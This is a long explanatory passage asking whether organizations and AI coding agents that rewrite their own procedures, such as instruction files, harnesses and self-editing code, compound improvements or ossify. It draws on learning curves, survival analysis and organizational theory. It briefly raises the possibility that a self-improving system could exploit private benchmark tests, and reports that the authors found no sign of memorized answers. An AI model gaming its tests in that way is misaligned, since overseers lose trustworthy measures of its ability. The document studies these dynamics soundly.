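# Do Systems That Rewrite Their Own Procedures Improve or Ossify?

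## What it means for a system to rewrite its own procedures

Procedures are the written or coded instructions that govern how a system acts. An organization's procedures include safety rules, approval forms and admissions policies. An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by repeatedly calling tools, such as a file editor or a web browser. Its procedures are its prompts, tools and stored workflows. In self-revision, a system edits the procedures that govern its own later work. Organizations have done this for as long as they have written rules down. AI agents have done it mostly since 2025 and mostly in software development, where an agent's instructions are in ordinary text files that it can open and change.

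People disagree about whether self-revision keeps improving a system or fills it with instructions that nobody dares to remove. The answer affects forecasts of recursive self-improvement, in which improvements to an AI system increase its ability to make further improvements.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts every session afresh except for some text files that it reads first. One of these, CLAUDE.md, holds standing instructions for the project. Suppose the agent saves a change to the shared code without running the tests two days in a row. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends adding an instruction when the agent repeats a mistake, so a developer adds a line telling it to run the tests before saving. Every later session loads that line, even if it doesn't involve tests. Developers keep such files to avoid explaining the same rules each time, according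 to *Agent READMEs* (2025). In *My AI Adoption Journey*, Hashimoto (2026) describes the file for Ghostty, a terminal program. Each line responds to something an agent did wrong, and he reports that the file has almost completely stopped those errors.

Suppose an accounts office pays a forged invoice. The manager writes a rule that two people must sign every payment above $5,000, and every new clerk learns it. Ten years later, the bank may run its own check for forged invoices and the second signature may catch nothing, but someone would have to know that before removing the rule.

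A person wrote the line in the Claude Code case, but often the agent writes such lines itself. Claude Code also keeps notes that the model writes for itself from the corrections it receives. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software project at OpenAI in which the agent wrote everything, including the first version of its own instruction file. When the agent struggled, the engineers worked out what was missing and had it write the fix. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes systems by "the locus of autonomy", meaning whether engineers schedule the updates or the agent learns continuously from its own experience. Many projects fall between the two. The maintainer, meaning the person or model that adds, edits and removes instructions, faces much the same problem in either case, so files kept by hand also provide evidence about self-revision.

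### The harness and the revision loop

The harness is everything around a fixed language model that shapes how the model works. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) summarizes this as Agent = Model + Harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, list the harness's parts as prompts, tools, memory, checks on the work and control logic.

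Some of this is built into the product, and users can edit the rest. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight editable mechanisms across five coding agents. Context files such as CLAUDE.md load at every session. Skills hold reusable knowledge and workflows, and rules hold system-level instructions. Commands are shortcuts to stored prompts, hooks are scripts that run at set points in the agent's work, and subagents are specialised helpers that work in parallel. The last two mechanisms are settings files and connections to outside tools. Across the study's 2,853 software projects, context files were by far the most common mechanism and often the only one. Most of what is known about how harnesses change over time in real projects therefore concerns plain text.

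Editing a harness doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, Weng (2026) expects the near-term path to recursive self-improvement to begin with harness edits rather than with models rewriting their own weights.

The loop has five steps. The system acts, someone or something observes a failure, a maintainer proposes a change, the change goes through a test, and the maintainer keeps it or discards it. When software runs the whole loop, proposing harness edits, scoring them on tasks and keeping the best, the process is harness evolution. Wang and colleagues write the proposal step as

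$$h_k = \mathcal{M}(\Phi(\mathcal{C}_{k-1})).$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_{k-1}$ is the store of earlier harnesses and the agent's attempts under each, $\Phi$ turns that store into a readable summary of what went wrong, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the proposer, the model that suggests the next harness $h_k$. The executor is the model that does the tasks. The same model can be both proposer and executor.

Self-Harness, a system that Weng describes, follows the steps in a strict form. It runs the agent on a set of tasks and groups the failures by underlying cause, since two runs that both time out may have gone wrong for different reasons. The same model then proposes narrow edits, using the editable parts of the harness, the failure patterns, the behaviour it should preserve and a summary of edits already tried. The system tests each candidate edit on two sets of tasks, accepts only those that lower neither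 score, and logs the rest.

An instruction file like the one in the opening example usually gets the first three steps but not the last two. The developer sees a failure and writes a line, but doesn't test it. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* warns of this case, an agent that "encodes rules but never finds out whether they worked". Anthropic's official advice also covers adding rules more fully than removing them. It lists four occasions for adding to the file and recommends a periodic review for removal.

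### Births, removals and the hazard rate

Researchers who study organizations use archives to record when each rule in a rulebook was created, revised or suspended. They have done this for Stanford University's rules, and *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) applies the same method to the instruction files of coding agents.

The central quantity is the hazard, the chance that an event happens at a given step if it has not happened already. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same definition for the step at which an agent ends its task. For instructions, the event is deletion, and the deletion hazard $h(a)$ is the chance that an instruction still in force is deleted at age $a$. Records always end before some instructions have been deleted. Analysts call these instructions censored and count them as having lasted at least until the record ended,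 without guessing when they would have been deleted.

The share of instructions that survive to age $a$ is the product of the chances of getting through each step:

$$S(a) = \prod_{k \le a} (1 - h(k)).$$

Suppose a maintainer adds five instructions every round. In one file, each instruction always has a 10% risk of being removed each round. In another, an instruction's risk starts at 10% and halves each round, to 5%, then 2.5%.

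| Rounds | Constant hazard: share surviving that long | Constant hazard: size of file | Falling hazard: share surviving that long | Falling hazard: size of file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5 | 90% | 5 |
| 5 | 59% | 20 | 82% | 22 |
| 10 | 35% | 33 | 81% | 42 |
| 20 | 12% | 44 | 81% | 83 |
| 100 | about 0% | 50 | 81% | 408 |

The first file stops growing at fifty instructions, because removing a tenth of them then offsets the five added each round. The second keeps gaining roughly four instructions a round indefinitely, because about 81% of those added are never removed. This happens even though the task has not changed and the maintainer adds instructions at the same pace. After five rounds, the two files still look almost alike.

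Chakrabarti's general condition is that a file settles at a finite size only if the expected lifetime of an instruction is finite. This can hold even when the risk of removal falls as an instruction ages, provided the risk falls slowly enough. If the risk were two thirds in an instruction's first round, two quarters in its second, two fifths in its third and so on, the file would level off at ten instructions.

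The hazard for a whole file can also fall when no instruction's own risk of removal changes. If half the instructions have a 40% risk of removal each round and the other half have a 2% risk, the rate for the whole file starts at 21% and drops to about 2% by the eleventh round, because nearly all the high-risk instructions have gone. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes this point about the rate at which agents fail during long tasks, and notes that demographers have known it for decades. Anyone arguing from a falling hazard that maintainers grow afraid of removing old instructions has to rule out this explanation first.

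### Three outcomes and how to tell them apart

Self-revision could go three ways. In compounding improvement, each round of changes raises performance on new tasks and makes later rounds more productive. On a plateau, early changes help and later ones add little. In ossification, procedures pile up, and the system removes them less often and becomes less able to adapt.

The most important measurement is the score on held-out tasks at a fixed budget. A harness can come to fit the search set, the tasks the maintainer uses to choose changes, so a fair test needs tasks kept out of the search. Wang and colleagues split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, into 45 for proposing changes, 10 for picking the best harness and 34 for the final measurement. Under the strict condition, no score on a held-out task ever influences what the maintainer keeps. Self-Harness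 falls slightly short of this. Weng's account describes the second set of tasks as held out, but Self-Harness uses their scores to choose which edits to keep, so over many rounds a harness could come to fit that set as well.

The budget matters because of test-time scaling, which means raising scores by using more computation on each task, for example by making several attempts. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, three models averaged 67.6% on Terminal-Bench with one attempt per task. With the same harness but five attempts, and the benchmark's own tests to pick out a successful one, they averaged 82.0%. A self-revising system that also makes many attempts can raise its score that much without better procedures, so a fair comparison gives the unrevised system the same number of attempts.

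Rising scores alone do not amount to compounding, which also requires later revisions to be at least as productive as early ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes gains on tasks from improvements in the procedure that produces updates, and notes that repeated optimization alone does not establish the latter. One direct test would be to give the original and revised systems the same number of rounds to improve on unfamiliar tasks and compare their gains. Looking only at the gain per round can mislead. A system that climbs from 40% to 60% in one round and from 90% to 95% in a later one has not necessarily become worse at improving, since it had only ten points left to gain.

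The number of procedures and the rate of removal are easier to observe, since anyone can count them from a file's history, but they are weaker evidence. A file may be long because the work is complicated, and removals may be rare because the instructions are good. Long files and rare removals become signs of ossification when the held-out score has stalled or dropped, or when the system copes badly with a change in its tasks.

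| Outcome | Held-out score at fixed budget | Gain from later revisions | Number of procedures | Rate of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | Keeps rising | Steady or growing | May rise or fall | High enough to clear out what no longer helps |
| Plateau | Rises, then levels off | Shrinks towards zero | Settles, or grows without effect | Varies |
| Ossification | Stalls or falls, above all when tasks change | Near zero or negative | Keeps growing | Falls as instructions age |

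There are three competing views of the likely outcome. The first is that the benefits of revision compound, because a rule written once helps every later session. Lopopolo calls such rules multipliers, since "once encoded, they apply everywhere at once". The second is that revision ossifies a system, because adding an instruction is easy, but deleting one safely requires knowing why it is there, and according to Chakrabarti maintainers soon lose that knowledge. The third is that neither tendency is built in, and the outcome depends on how maintainers select changes and retire old ones. Lopopolo's own project gives some support to the third view. The team's single large instruction file turned into a "graveyard of stale rules", so the engineers cut it to an index of about 100 lines and set an agent to search regularly for documentation that no longer matched the code.

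### Where agents differ from organizations

Evidence from offices and universities applies only partly to agents. Organizations can rarely run anything close to a controlled experiment on a single rule. An accounts office, for example, cannot process last year's invoices once with the second signature and once without, using the same clerks with no memory of the first run. A developer can do almost exactly that with an agent by copying it, deleting a line from one copy, running both on the same tasks and comparing the results.

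A maintainer can easily test the deletion of one instruction, but auditing a whole file is much harder. Chakrabarti points out that two instructions may cover the same need, so that removing either one does no harm but removing both brings the old failure back. To be certain about a file of twenty instructions, a maintainer would have to test every combination, and there are more than a million.

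Coding agents also lack the organizational memory of an office, where a clerk may remember the forged invoice or know whom to ask about it. According to *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, an agent cannot tell "which convention is load-bearing and which is just habit". It knows the reason for a rule only if that reason is in a file it reads.

Finally, the model that carries out the procedures changes every few months. In July 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 as the successor to Opus 4.8, and Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, noted that it came with its own prompting guide and an article on the "new rules of context engineering" for that generation. Some of the old instructions will have made up for weaknesses that the new model does not have. Changing models also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a score that rises over a year may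 be due entirely to newer models rather than better procedures. A fair test of self-revision therefore has to use the same model throughout.

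## The case that self-revision compounds

People who expect self-revision to compound think of procedures as stored experience. If an accounts office starts requiring a second signature after paying a forged invoice, a clerk who joins ten years later still benefits from that mistake. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe organizations as learning "by encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior". Each worker starts with what earlier workers learned and adds a little, so the next one starts with more.

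### Learning curves

The best evidence for this in organizations comes from factories, where costs often fall as a plant gains experience with a product. Economists summarize the pattern as a learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a fixed share each time the total number of units produced doubles. If $C(n)$ is the cost of the $n$th unit, then

$$C(n) = C(1)\,n^{-b},$$

and each doubling multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$.

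Suppose the first aircraft of a new type takes 100,000 hours to assemble and each doubling of output cuts the hours per aircraft by 20%, which makes $b$ about 0.32. The second aircraft takes 80,000 hours, the fourth 64,000, the eighth 51,200 and the thousandth about 10,800. Jovanovic (1995) reports that real gains range from a few percent for some individual tasks to tenfold for group work such as assembling airframes. He also cautions that much of what looks like learning by doing is costly investment. Manufacturers train workers and assign extra engineers when production starts, and that spending has lasting effects on productivity, so falling costs don't prove that anyone learned from doing the work.

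*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) studies a car assembly plant that makes nearly 200,000 cars a year through several hundred separate operations, using data detailed enough to look for where the learning went. The main result, as summarized in *Learning by Doing* (Picker, 2012), is that each tenfold increase in the number of cars built so far halved the average defect rate, or about 19% fewer defects per doubling.

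When the plant started a second shift, that shift began with a lower average defect rate than the first shift's. Absent workers raised the defect rate only slightly. The same operations tended to go wrong most often on both shifts, although different people carried them out. Levitt and colleagues conclude that workers were important in acquiring the knowledge, but that most of it ended up in the plant's equipment and organization. This supports the idea that a system can retain what its members learn. It is weaker evidence about rulebooks, because an adjusted machine and a rewritten instruction both count as knowledge stored in the plant.

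The learning curve also limits how much compounding can come from experience alone. If the pattern holds, the defect rate halves with each tenfold increase in the total number of cars built. At 200,000 cars a year, the plant needs about five weeks to get from its 2,000th car to its 20,000th, another eleven months to reach its 200,000th, and then nine years to reach its two-millionth. The defect rate would keep falling by a steady percentage each year only if the total number of cars built also grew by a constant percentage each year.

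Agents might escape this slowdown in two ways. A developer can run many copies of an agent at once and collect their lessons in one shared file, so experience can build up much faster than in a factory. An agent might also get better at revising its procedures, so each revision would achieve more.

### Agents that edit their own code

A coding agent's harness is largely code, so improving the harness is a coding task. An agent that becomes better at coding should therefore become better at improving itself. Such an agent runs the revision loop on its own code. The system also saves each tested version and its score in an archive, then picks one archived version to make the next edit.

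Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built an early system of this kind. They wanted gains in coding ability to help with later rounds of revision, "hopefully compounding". In each round, the best version so far looks through the archive, chooses an improvement and writes it into its own code. The measure of "best" combines success with cost and speed:

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right).$$

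Here $p$ is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, $c$ is the cost in dollars and $t$ is the time in seconds. A correct solution that costs two dollars and takes 150 seconds has a utility of 0.825. The system stops any attempt at 300 seconds and halves that attempt's utility.

The agent ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and fifteen rounds cost about $7,000. The tasks included 50 from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent has to fix reported problems in real Python projects so that hidden tests pass. The score on those 50 tasks rose unevenly from 17% to 53% by the fourteenth round and ended at 51%. The first edit lowered it to 14%, the fourth brought it to 38%, and it was down to 27% after both the eighth and the thirteenth. With only 50 tasks, luck can easily move a score by seven points, so some of these swings are noise, but the overall rise is too large to be noise.

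The agent's edits were sensible. The first version could only overwrite whole files, and the agent soon wrote tools for changing part of a file. In the ninth round it added a tool that finds where a piece of code is defined, and the score rose from 27% to 47%.

There are reasons to discount the headline figure. The five-minute limit held down the early scores, and Robeyns and colleagues say that much of the initial improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing. The 50 tasks were also part of the search set, so they don't test performance on new work. On contest mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the system found little to improve because the underlying reasoning model already did well without it. Early ideas also strongly influenced later ones. A run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, often produced variations of it.

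Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid that trap in *Darwin Gödel Machine* with a system that builds on a wider range of its own versions. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. It also keeps many variants available, as evolution does.

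It starts with one agent that has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the records of the parent's failures and proposes one new feature, which the parent then writes into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The chance of picking version $i$ as a parent is proportional to

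$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n_i$ is the number of working versions already descended directly from it. A version that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to build on the weaker version.

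After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. OpenHands, a leading open-source agent designed by hand, scored 51% on the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with one part changed, using a smaller set of Polyglot tasks.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (subset) |
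|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The most direct evidence for compounding comes from comparing the full system, in which improved agents write the edits, with a version in which the original agent writes every edit. The fixed-editor version improved early and then tapered off, and the full system finished about ten points higher on both benchmarks. Extra computation may account for part of the gap, because the full run on SWE-bench took two weeks and about $22,000, more than twice the cost of the fixed-editor run.

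Self-editing achieved almost nothing without the archive, because one bad edit made every later edit harder. Always choosing the best version from the archive helped much less than choosing widely. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. An acceptance rule as strict as Self-Harness's would have rejected both, along with the improvements built on them.

Test-time scaling probably also accounts for part of the rise, since the final agent could attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

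Another worry is that o1 could see the benchmark's private tests when it diagnosed failures. Zhang and colleagues inspected the edits and found no sign that the agent had memorized answers, and the improvements partly carried over to other settings. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the starting harness solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the version evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5%. That evolved version also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the starting agent's score. The harness evolved on Polyglot gained only about one percentage point on that benchmark when run with either of two other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

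These were early results, and later systems have extended the design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of all of a version's descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools while working on a task. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent edit the step that proposes changes, which the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed.

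### Adding lessons without rewriting the rest

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case that accumulating written instructions can itself be useful. It argues that language models do better with long, detailed guidance and can work out which parts matter, while people often benefit from short general rules. This addresses a sceptic who accepts that tested changes to code help but expects written instructions to become a burden as they accumulate.

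Zhang and colleagues designed their method, ACE, to address a failure they saw in an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet. That system had a model rewrite its entire store of lessons as it worked through tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates email, file and other applications. By step 60 the store held 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words), and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the store to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no stored lessons. They call this context collapse. They also describe a related problem, brevity bias, in which repeated optimization shrinks a prompt to generic advice and loses the specific warnings that made it useful.

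ACE updates a list of lessons a few items at a time and never has a model rewrite the whole list. One copy of the model attempts a task, a second reviews the attempt and extracts lessons, and a third turns those lessons into short separate items, such as a strategy or a common mistake. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or did harm. Ordinary code then adds the new items to the list and updates the counts on old ones. From time to time, the system compares items by meaning and removes duplicates. A bad update can therefore damage only a few items.

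The team compared ACE with GEPA, a method that evolves a prompt by proposing and testing new versions. Both used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and learned from training tasks before attempting separate test tasks.

| Benchmark | No stored lessons | GEPA | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4% | 46.4% | 59.4% |
| Financial analysis | 69.1% | 72.5% | 81.9% |
| Medical diagnosis | 75.2% | 76.4% | 90.2% |
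| Database queries | 47.8% | 52.2% | 52.9% |

Most of the AppWorld gain depended on adding items without rewriting the rest. On the easier of the two AppWorld test sets, ACE raised the average score by 17.0 points with item-by-item updates and by only 3.6 points without them. This is strong evidence that a growing list of lessons can improve work on new tasks. The result also avoids two problems with the Darwin Gödel Machine's result, because the test tasks played no part in the learning and each agent got one attempt per task. However, ACE read about twice as much text per test task, although reusing stored computation can greatly reduce the processing needed for most of the extra text.

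The evidence that the gains continue is weaker. One pass through the AppWorld training tasks raised the average score by 14.4 points, and allowing up to five passes raised it by 17.0, so the later passes added little. But those passes repeated the same tasks, and the system might have learned more from new ones. On a financial labelling benchmark, raising the maximum length of the list from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens barely changed the score (78.6% against 78.3%). The benefit seems to have come from keeping specific lessons intact rather than from having as many as possible.

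The lessons also have to be right, so accumulation needs some reliable way of telling success from failure. When the agent learned during the test itself, without correct answers to check against, its score on that benchmark fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. ACE can still tolerate a fair number of bad lessons. When Zhang and colleagues told the reviewing model to insert harmful lessons at every fifth step, the score stayed well above the baseline. It fell below the baseline only when the model inserted them at every step. Zhang and colleagues also accept that some tasks need very little guidance. A puzzle with one fixed strategy, for example, may need only a single rule.

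### What the view predicts

If self-revision compounds, several things should be true of organizations and agents.

- With the same model and a fixed budget, scores on held-out tasks should keep rising as revision continues. A learning curve is not enough for this. Each round should remove at least as large a share of the remaining failures as the round before.
- An improved agent should write better revisions than the original agent when both have the same budget and work on unfamiliar tasks.
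- Old procedures should still be useful. Deleting them should usually lower the score, and a long file of tested lessons should beat a short summary of them.
- Much of the benefit should survive a change of model, as it survived a change of workers at the car plant.
- Organizations should need fewer new rules as their rulebooks grow, because existing rules will already cover more of the problems that come up.

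## The case that self-revision ossifies

People who expect ossification argue that learning makes a system better at the procedures it already has, so alternatives look worse than they are. They also argue that maintainers add procedures more readily than they remove them. Most of these arguments predate language models and come from research on organizations, human problem-solving and software. Some apply to agents better than others.

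### The competency trap

An organization gets better at the procedures it uses, so its results with a procedure reflect practice as well as the procedure's potential. Levitt and March describe a competency trap, in which good results with an inferior procedure lead an organization to keep using it and so to get too little practice with a better one to make switching worthwhile.

Suppose an accounts office gets 70 points of value from each batch of invoices under its familiar procedure. A better procedure would yield 50 points from the first batch, rising by 5 with each later batch to a maximum of 100.

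| Batch | Familiar procedure | New procedure | Total gain or loss from switching so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 50 | −20 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | −45 |
| 5 | 70 | 70 | −50 |
| 7 | 70 | 80 | −35 |
| 9 | 70 | 90 | 0 |
| 20 | 70 | 100 | +325 |

A manager who looks only at the next batch never switches, because the new procedure would score 50 points on it and the familiar one would score 70. Switching would break even after nine batches and eventually gain 30 points on every batch. If the manager waits while practice raises the familiar procedure to 80 points, switching takes 14 batches to break even, and at 90 points it takes 28.

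Levitt and March also write that an organization is unlikely to get stuck in this trap if the new procedure has far more potential than the old one, or if people learn the new one quickly. In the example, a gain of 10 points per batch instead of 5 would cut the break-even time to five batches. Learning quickly which procedure to prefer makes the trap more likely, because one poor trial can be enough to rule out the better option.

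A language model with fixed weights doesn't improve with practice, but its harness can. Suppose an instruction file contains forty lines about the quirks of one testing tool. A better tool starts with no such lines, so it may well do worse than the old one on the next task. Self-Harness accepts an edit only if neither of its two scores drops, so it would reject the switch, as the manager did. The Darwin Gödel Machine could make the switch because it keeps weaker versions and sometimes builds on them. A developer can also give the new tool nine trial tasks on a copy of the project while the old one stays in use. The trap is a real risk for agents, but a maintainer can avoid much of it by choosing a different acceptance rule.

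Untested instructions bring a related problem, which Levitt and March call superstitious learning. People feel sure they have learned something, but they are wrong about which action caused which result. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in one session out of fifty, and a developer adds a line that has no effect on it. There is still a chance of $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%, that the next twenty sessions will pass without the mistake and the line will seem to have worked.

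### Exploration and exploitation

The competency trap is one case of a more general problem. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguishes exploration (trying new possibilities) from exploitation (refining and using what already works). Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so an organization that learns from its results tends to do more of it. March argues that this makes learning effective in the short run but potentially self-destructive in the long run.

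He used a simulation to study how this could happen. The world consists of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. An organization has 50 members, and each member has a right belief, a wrong belief or no belief about each fact. The organization also has a code, a shared set of official beliefs, which starts out blank.

In each period, members learn from the code. Where a member's belief differs from the code's, the member adopts the code's belief with probability $p_1$, the rate of socialization. The code also learns from the members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of these better-informed members disagree with the code about a fact, the code adopts their view with probability

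$$1-(1-p_2)^k,$$

where $p_2$ is the code's learning rate and $k$ is the number of better-informed members who disagree minus the number who agree. With $p_2 = 0.5$, a margin of one gives a 50% chance of change and a margin of three gives 87.5%.

Eventually everyone agrees with the code and changes stop. March found that the organization's beliefs were more accurate at that point when members had learned the code more slowly. They were by far the most accurate when the code also learned quickly from those members. A member who adopts the code at once usually becomes better informed, but the code can then learn nothing from that member. Slow learners keep their differing beliefs for longer, and some of those beliefs are right.

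March then gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in each period. The code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to the level of guessing, because the members had come to agree with the code and nobody was left to correct it. At that rate of change, the advantage over guessing of a code that has stopped changing would shrink by 4% per period, halving about every 17 periods. A code that is correct on 90% of the facts when it freezes would be correct on about 70% after 17 periods and 60% after 34.

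Replacing about 10% of the members in each period prevented the collapse. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they disagreed with the code and were sometimes right.

An agent's instruction file resembles the organizational code in March's simulation. Every copy of the agent reads the file before starting work, which is close to the instant socialization that did badly in the simulation. Replacing the model with a newer one may not help as much as recruits did, since the new model reads the same file first. To get the same benefit, a maintainer would have to run some sessions without the file and compare the results.

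However, the members in March's simulation never observe the world. They learn only from the organizational code, which is updated only from their beliefs. A coding agent can run a test and see it fail, even if every instruction in its file implies that it should pass. The simulation is therefore a better guide to instructions that nobody checks than to a loop that tests each change. Still, the Darwin Gödel Machine results fit March's argument, since that system did worse when it always built on its best version.

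### Structural inertia

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that organizations resist change partly because those that resist it are more likely to survive. Customers, lenders and regulators prefer organizations that deliver the same quality each time and can account for their decisions. Organizations achieve this with stable roles and routines, but that stability also makes both hard to change. Less reliable organizations fail more often, so the survivors tend to be the ones that change little. In a summary of his research, *Michael T. Hannan*, Hannan says that these pressures on organizations' core features make selection "a prime motor of population change", meaning that an industry changes largely because some organizations fail and different ones replace them.

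Studies in this tradition also tend to find that an organization is more likely to fail while it changes its core structure, whether or not the new structure is better.

The sociologist Robert Merton made a more pessimistic argument in 1940. He thought officials gradually come to treat rules as ends in themselves, so an organization follows its rules more closely but serves its clients less well. Max Weber, by contrast, saw consistent rule-following as a source of speed and reliability. Rockart and Mitchell (2006), in *High Point or Hobgoblin?*, tested the two views on American women's magazines from 1991 to 2004. They measured how closely each publisher kept to a few simple decision rules over time, then compared that consistency with the publisher's performance.

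More consistent publishers did better, and publishers did not easily become more consistent. The first result fits Hannan and Freeman's premise that reliability is valuable. Together, the results count against Merton's view that organizations drift into harmful rigidity. But both come from a single industry, and following a few rules closely is different from accumulating hundreds.

Inertia theory is also about survival rather than performance. A company that reorganizes every year, with a 5% risk of collapse each time, has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. Rivals that never reorganize may outlive it even if each successful reorganization makes it much better at its work. So the finding that old organizations are inert doesn't show that their procedures have made them worse.

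The argument also applies poorly to agents. A harness edit that breaks an agent is rarely fatal, because the developer can restore the previous version in seconds. In later formal versions of the theory, selection favours inertia more strongly when organizations are worse at foreseeing the effects of a change, but developers can often test those effects in advance. Inertia is more likely where many people depend on an agent behaving exactly as it did before, since they will object even to changes that raise its average score.

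### The bias toward adding

None of these arguments explains why procedures pile up, since an organization could be stuck with a short rulebook. One possible reason is that people who want to improve something tend to think first of adding to it.

*People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) tested this in eight experiments. In one, which the researchers described to UVA Today, the University of Virginia's news site, participants had to strengthen a Lego structure so that its platform could hold a masonry brick above a toy figure. They earned a dollar, minus ten cents for each Lego brick they added. The cheapest solution was to remove the existing support so that the platform sat directly on the layer below. About 60% added bricks instead.

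Telling people that removing pieces was free led more of them to do it, even though they already knew this. Many had not thought of removing anything. In other experiments, Adams and colleagues found that people missed good changes that removed something more often when distracted, or when they had only one chance to notice the drawbacks of adding. The researchers also counted the suggestions that staff and others had sent to the new leader of an organization, and found eight proposals to add something for each proposal to remove something.

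The effect is not the same everywhere. *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* reports variation along all three lines.

Language models learn from human writing, so they might have the same bias toward adding. *More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) asked several models how to make a tower of five Lego bricks and a tower of four the same height using the fewest pieces. Adding one brick and removing one brick are equally good answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a brick in 76% of its valid answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in all 1,000. Llama 3.1 70B removed a brick in 98%. The thousands of answers are less informative than they look because they all answer the same question. The Llama result also suggests that a model's preference can depend heavily on the task. In another test, closer to editing an instruction file, Mistral 7B, a small model,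 was asked to improve a written summary and made it longer in 59% to 75% of cases, depending on the version of the test.

*Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive solution strategies* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) is a more careful comparison of people with GPT-4 and GPT-4o on two tasks, making a pattern symmetrical and editing a summary. Both models added more often than people did.

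When removing was the more efficient solution, people added less, but GPT-4 added more. GPT-4o behaved like people in the summary task, but efficiency didn't affect its choices in the symmetry task. Positive wording led both models to add more in the summary task, as when they were asked to improve a summary rather than simply change it. This matters for self-revision because each round usually starts with a request to improve a prompt.

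All the models in these experiments are more than two years old. None was maintaining its own instructions or could see how an edit affected its score. The experiments make it plausible that a proposer will suggest too few deletions, but they don't establish how often current models do so. The bias may also be easy to correct. If mentioning removal was enough to change many people's minds, a maintainer may only need to tell the proposer to consider deletions in every round.

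A file can stop growing even if its maintainer is biased toward adding. Suppose a maintainer adds eight lines a round, and each line in the file has a 1% chance of being removed each round. When the file has 100 lines, the maintainer adds eight for every one removed, on average, the same ratio as in the suggestions to the new leader. But removals increase as the file gets longer, and growth stops at about 800 lines, when the maintainer removes as many lines as they add. For the file to grow forever, something else must also be true, such as maintainers forgetting why old lines are there, which is the mechanism in Chakrabarti's model.

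### Growing software and costly rules

Software engineers have dealt with accumulated instructions for longer than agent builders have. In the 1970s, Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady studied successive releases of OS/360, IBM's mainframe operating system. Lehman developed their observations into laws of software evolution. According to one, a program in real use becomes less and less satisfactory unless it keeps changing. According to another, it grows more complex as it changes unless someone works to hold its complexity steady or reduce it.

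Part of the reason is that new code can interact with any of the old code. Twenty instructions form 190 pairs that might conflict, and two hundred form 19,900, so checking every pair takes about a hundred times as much work after the file grows tenfold. Most maintainers won't check them all, so they become less sure of what each change will do.

Under Lehman's law of complexity, software becomes more complex unless people work to reduce the complexity. The law is therefore a reason to spend part of every round on cleanup, not a prediction that software must become unmanageable. Growth in large systems also does not always slow, although Lehman expected it to. By 2000, the Linux operating system had been growing at an increasing rate for years.

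Early AI researchers ran into a similar difficulty with programs that learned rules for themselves. In the 1980s Steven Minton worked on PRODIGY, a program that solved planning problems by searching through possible actions. After solving a problem, or failing to, it wrote rules about which options to prefer or skip next time. Each rule could save a lot of searching, but PRODIGY had to spend time checking whether the rule applied. Minton called the result the utility problem and measured the value of a rule as

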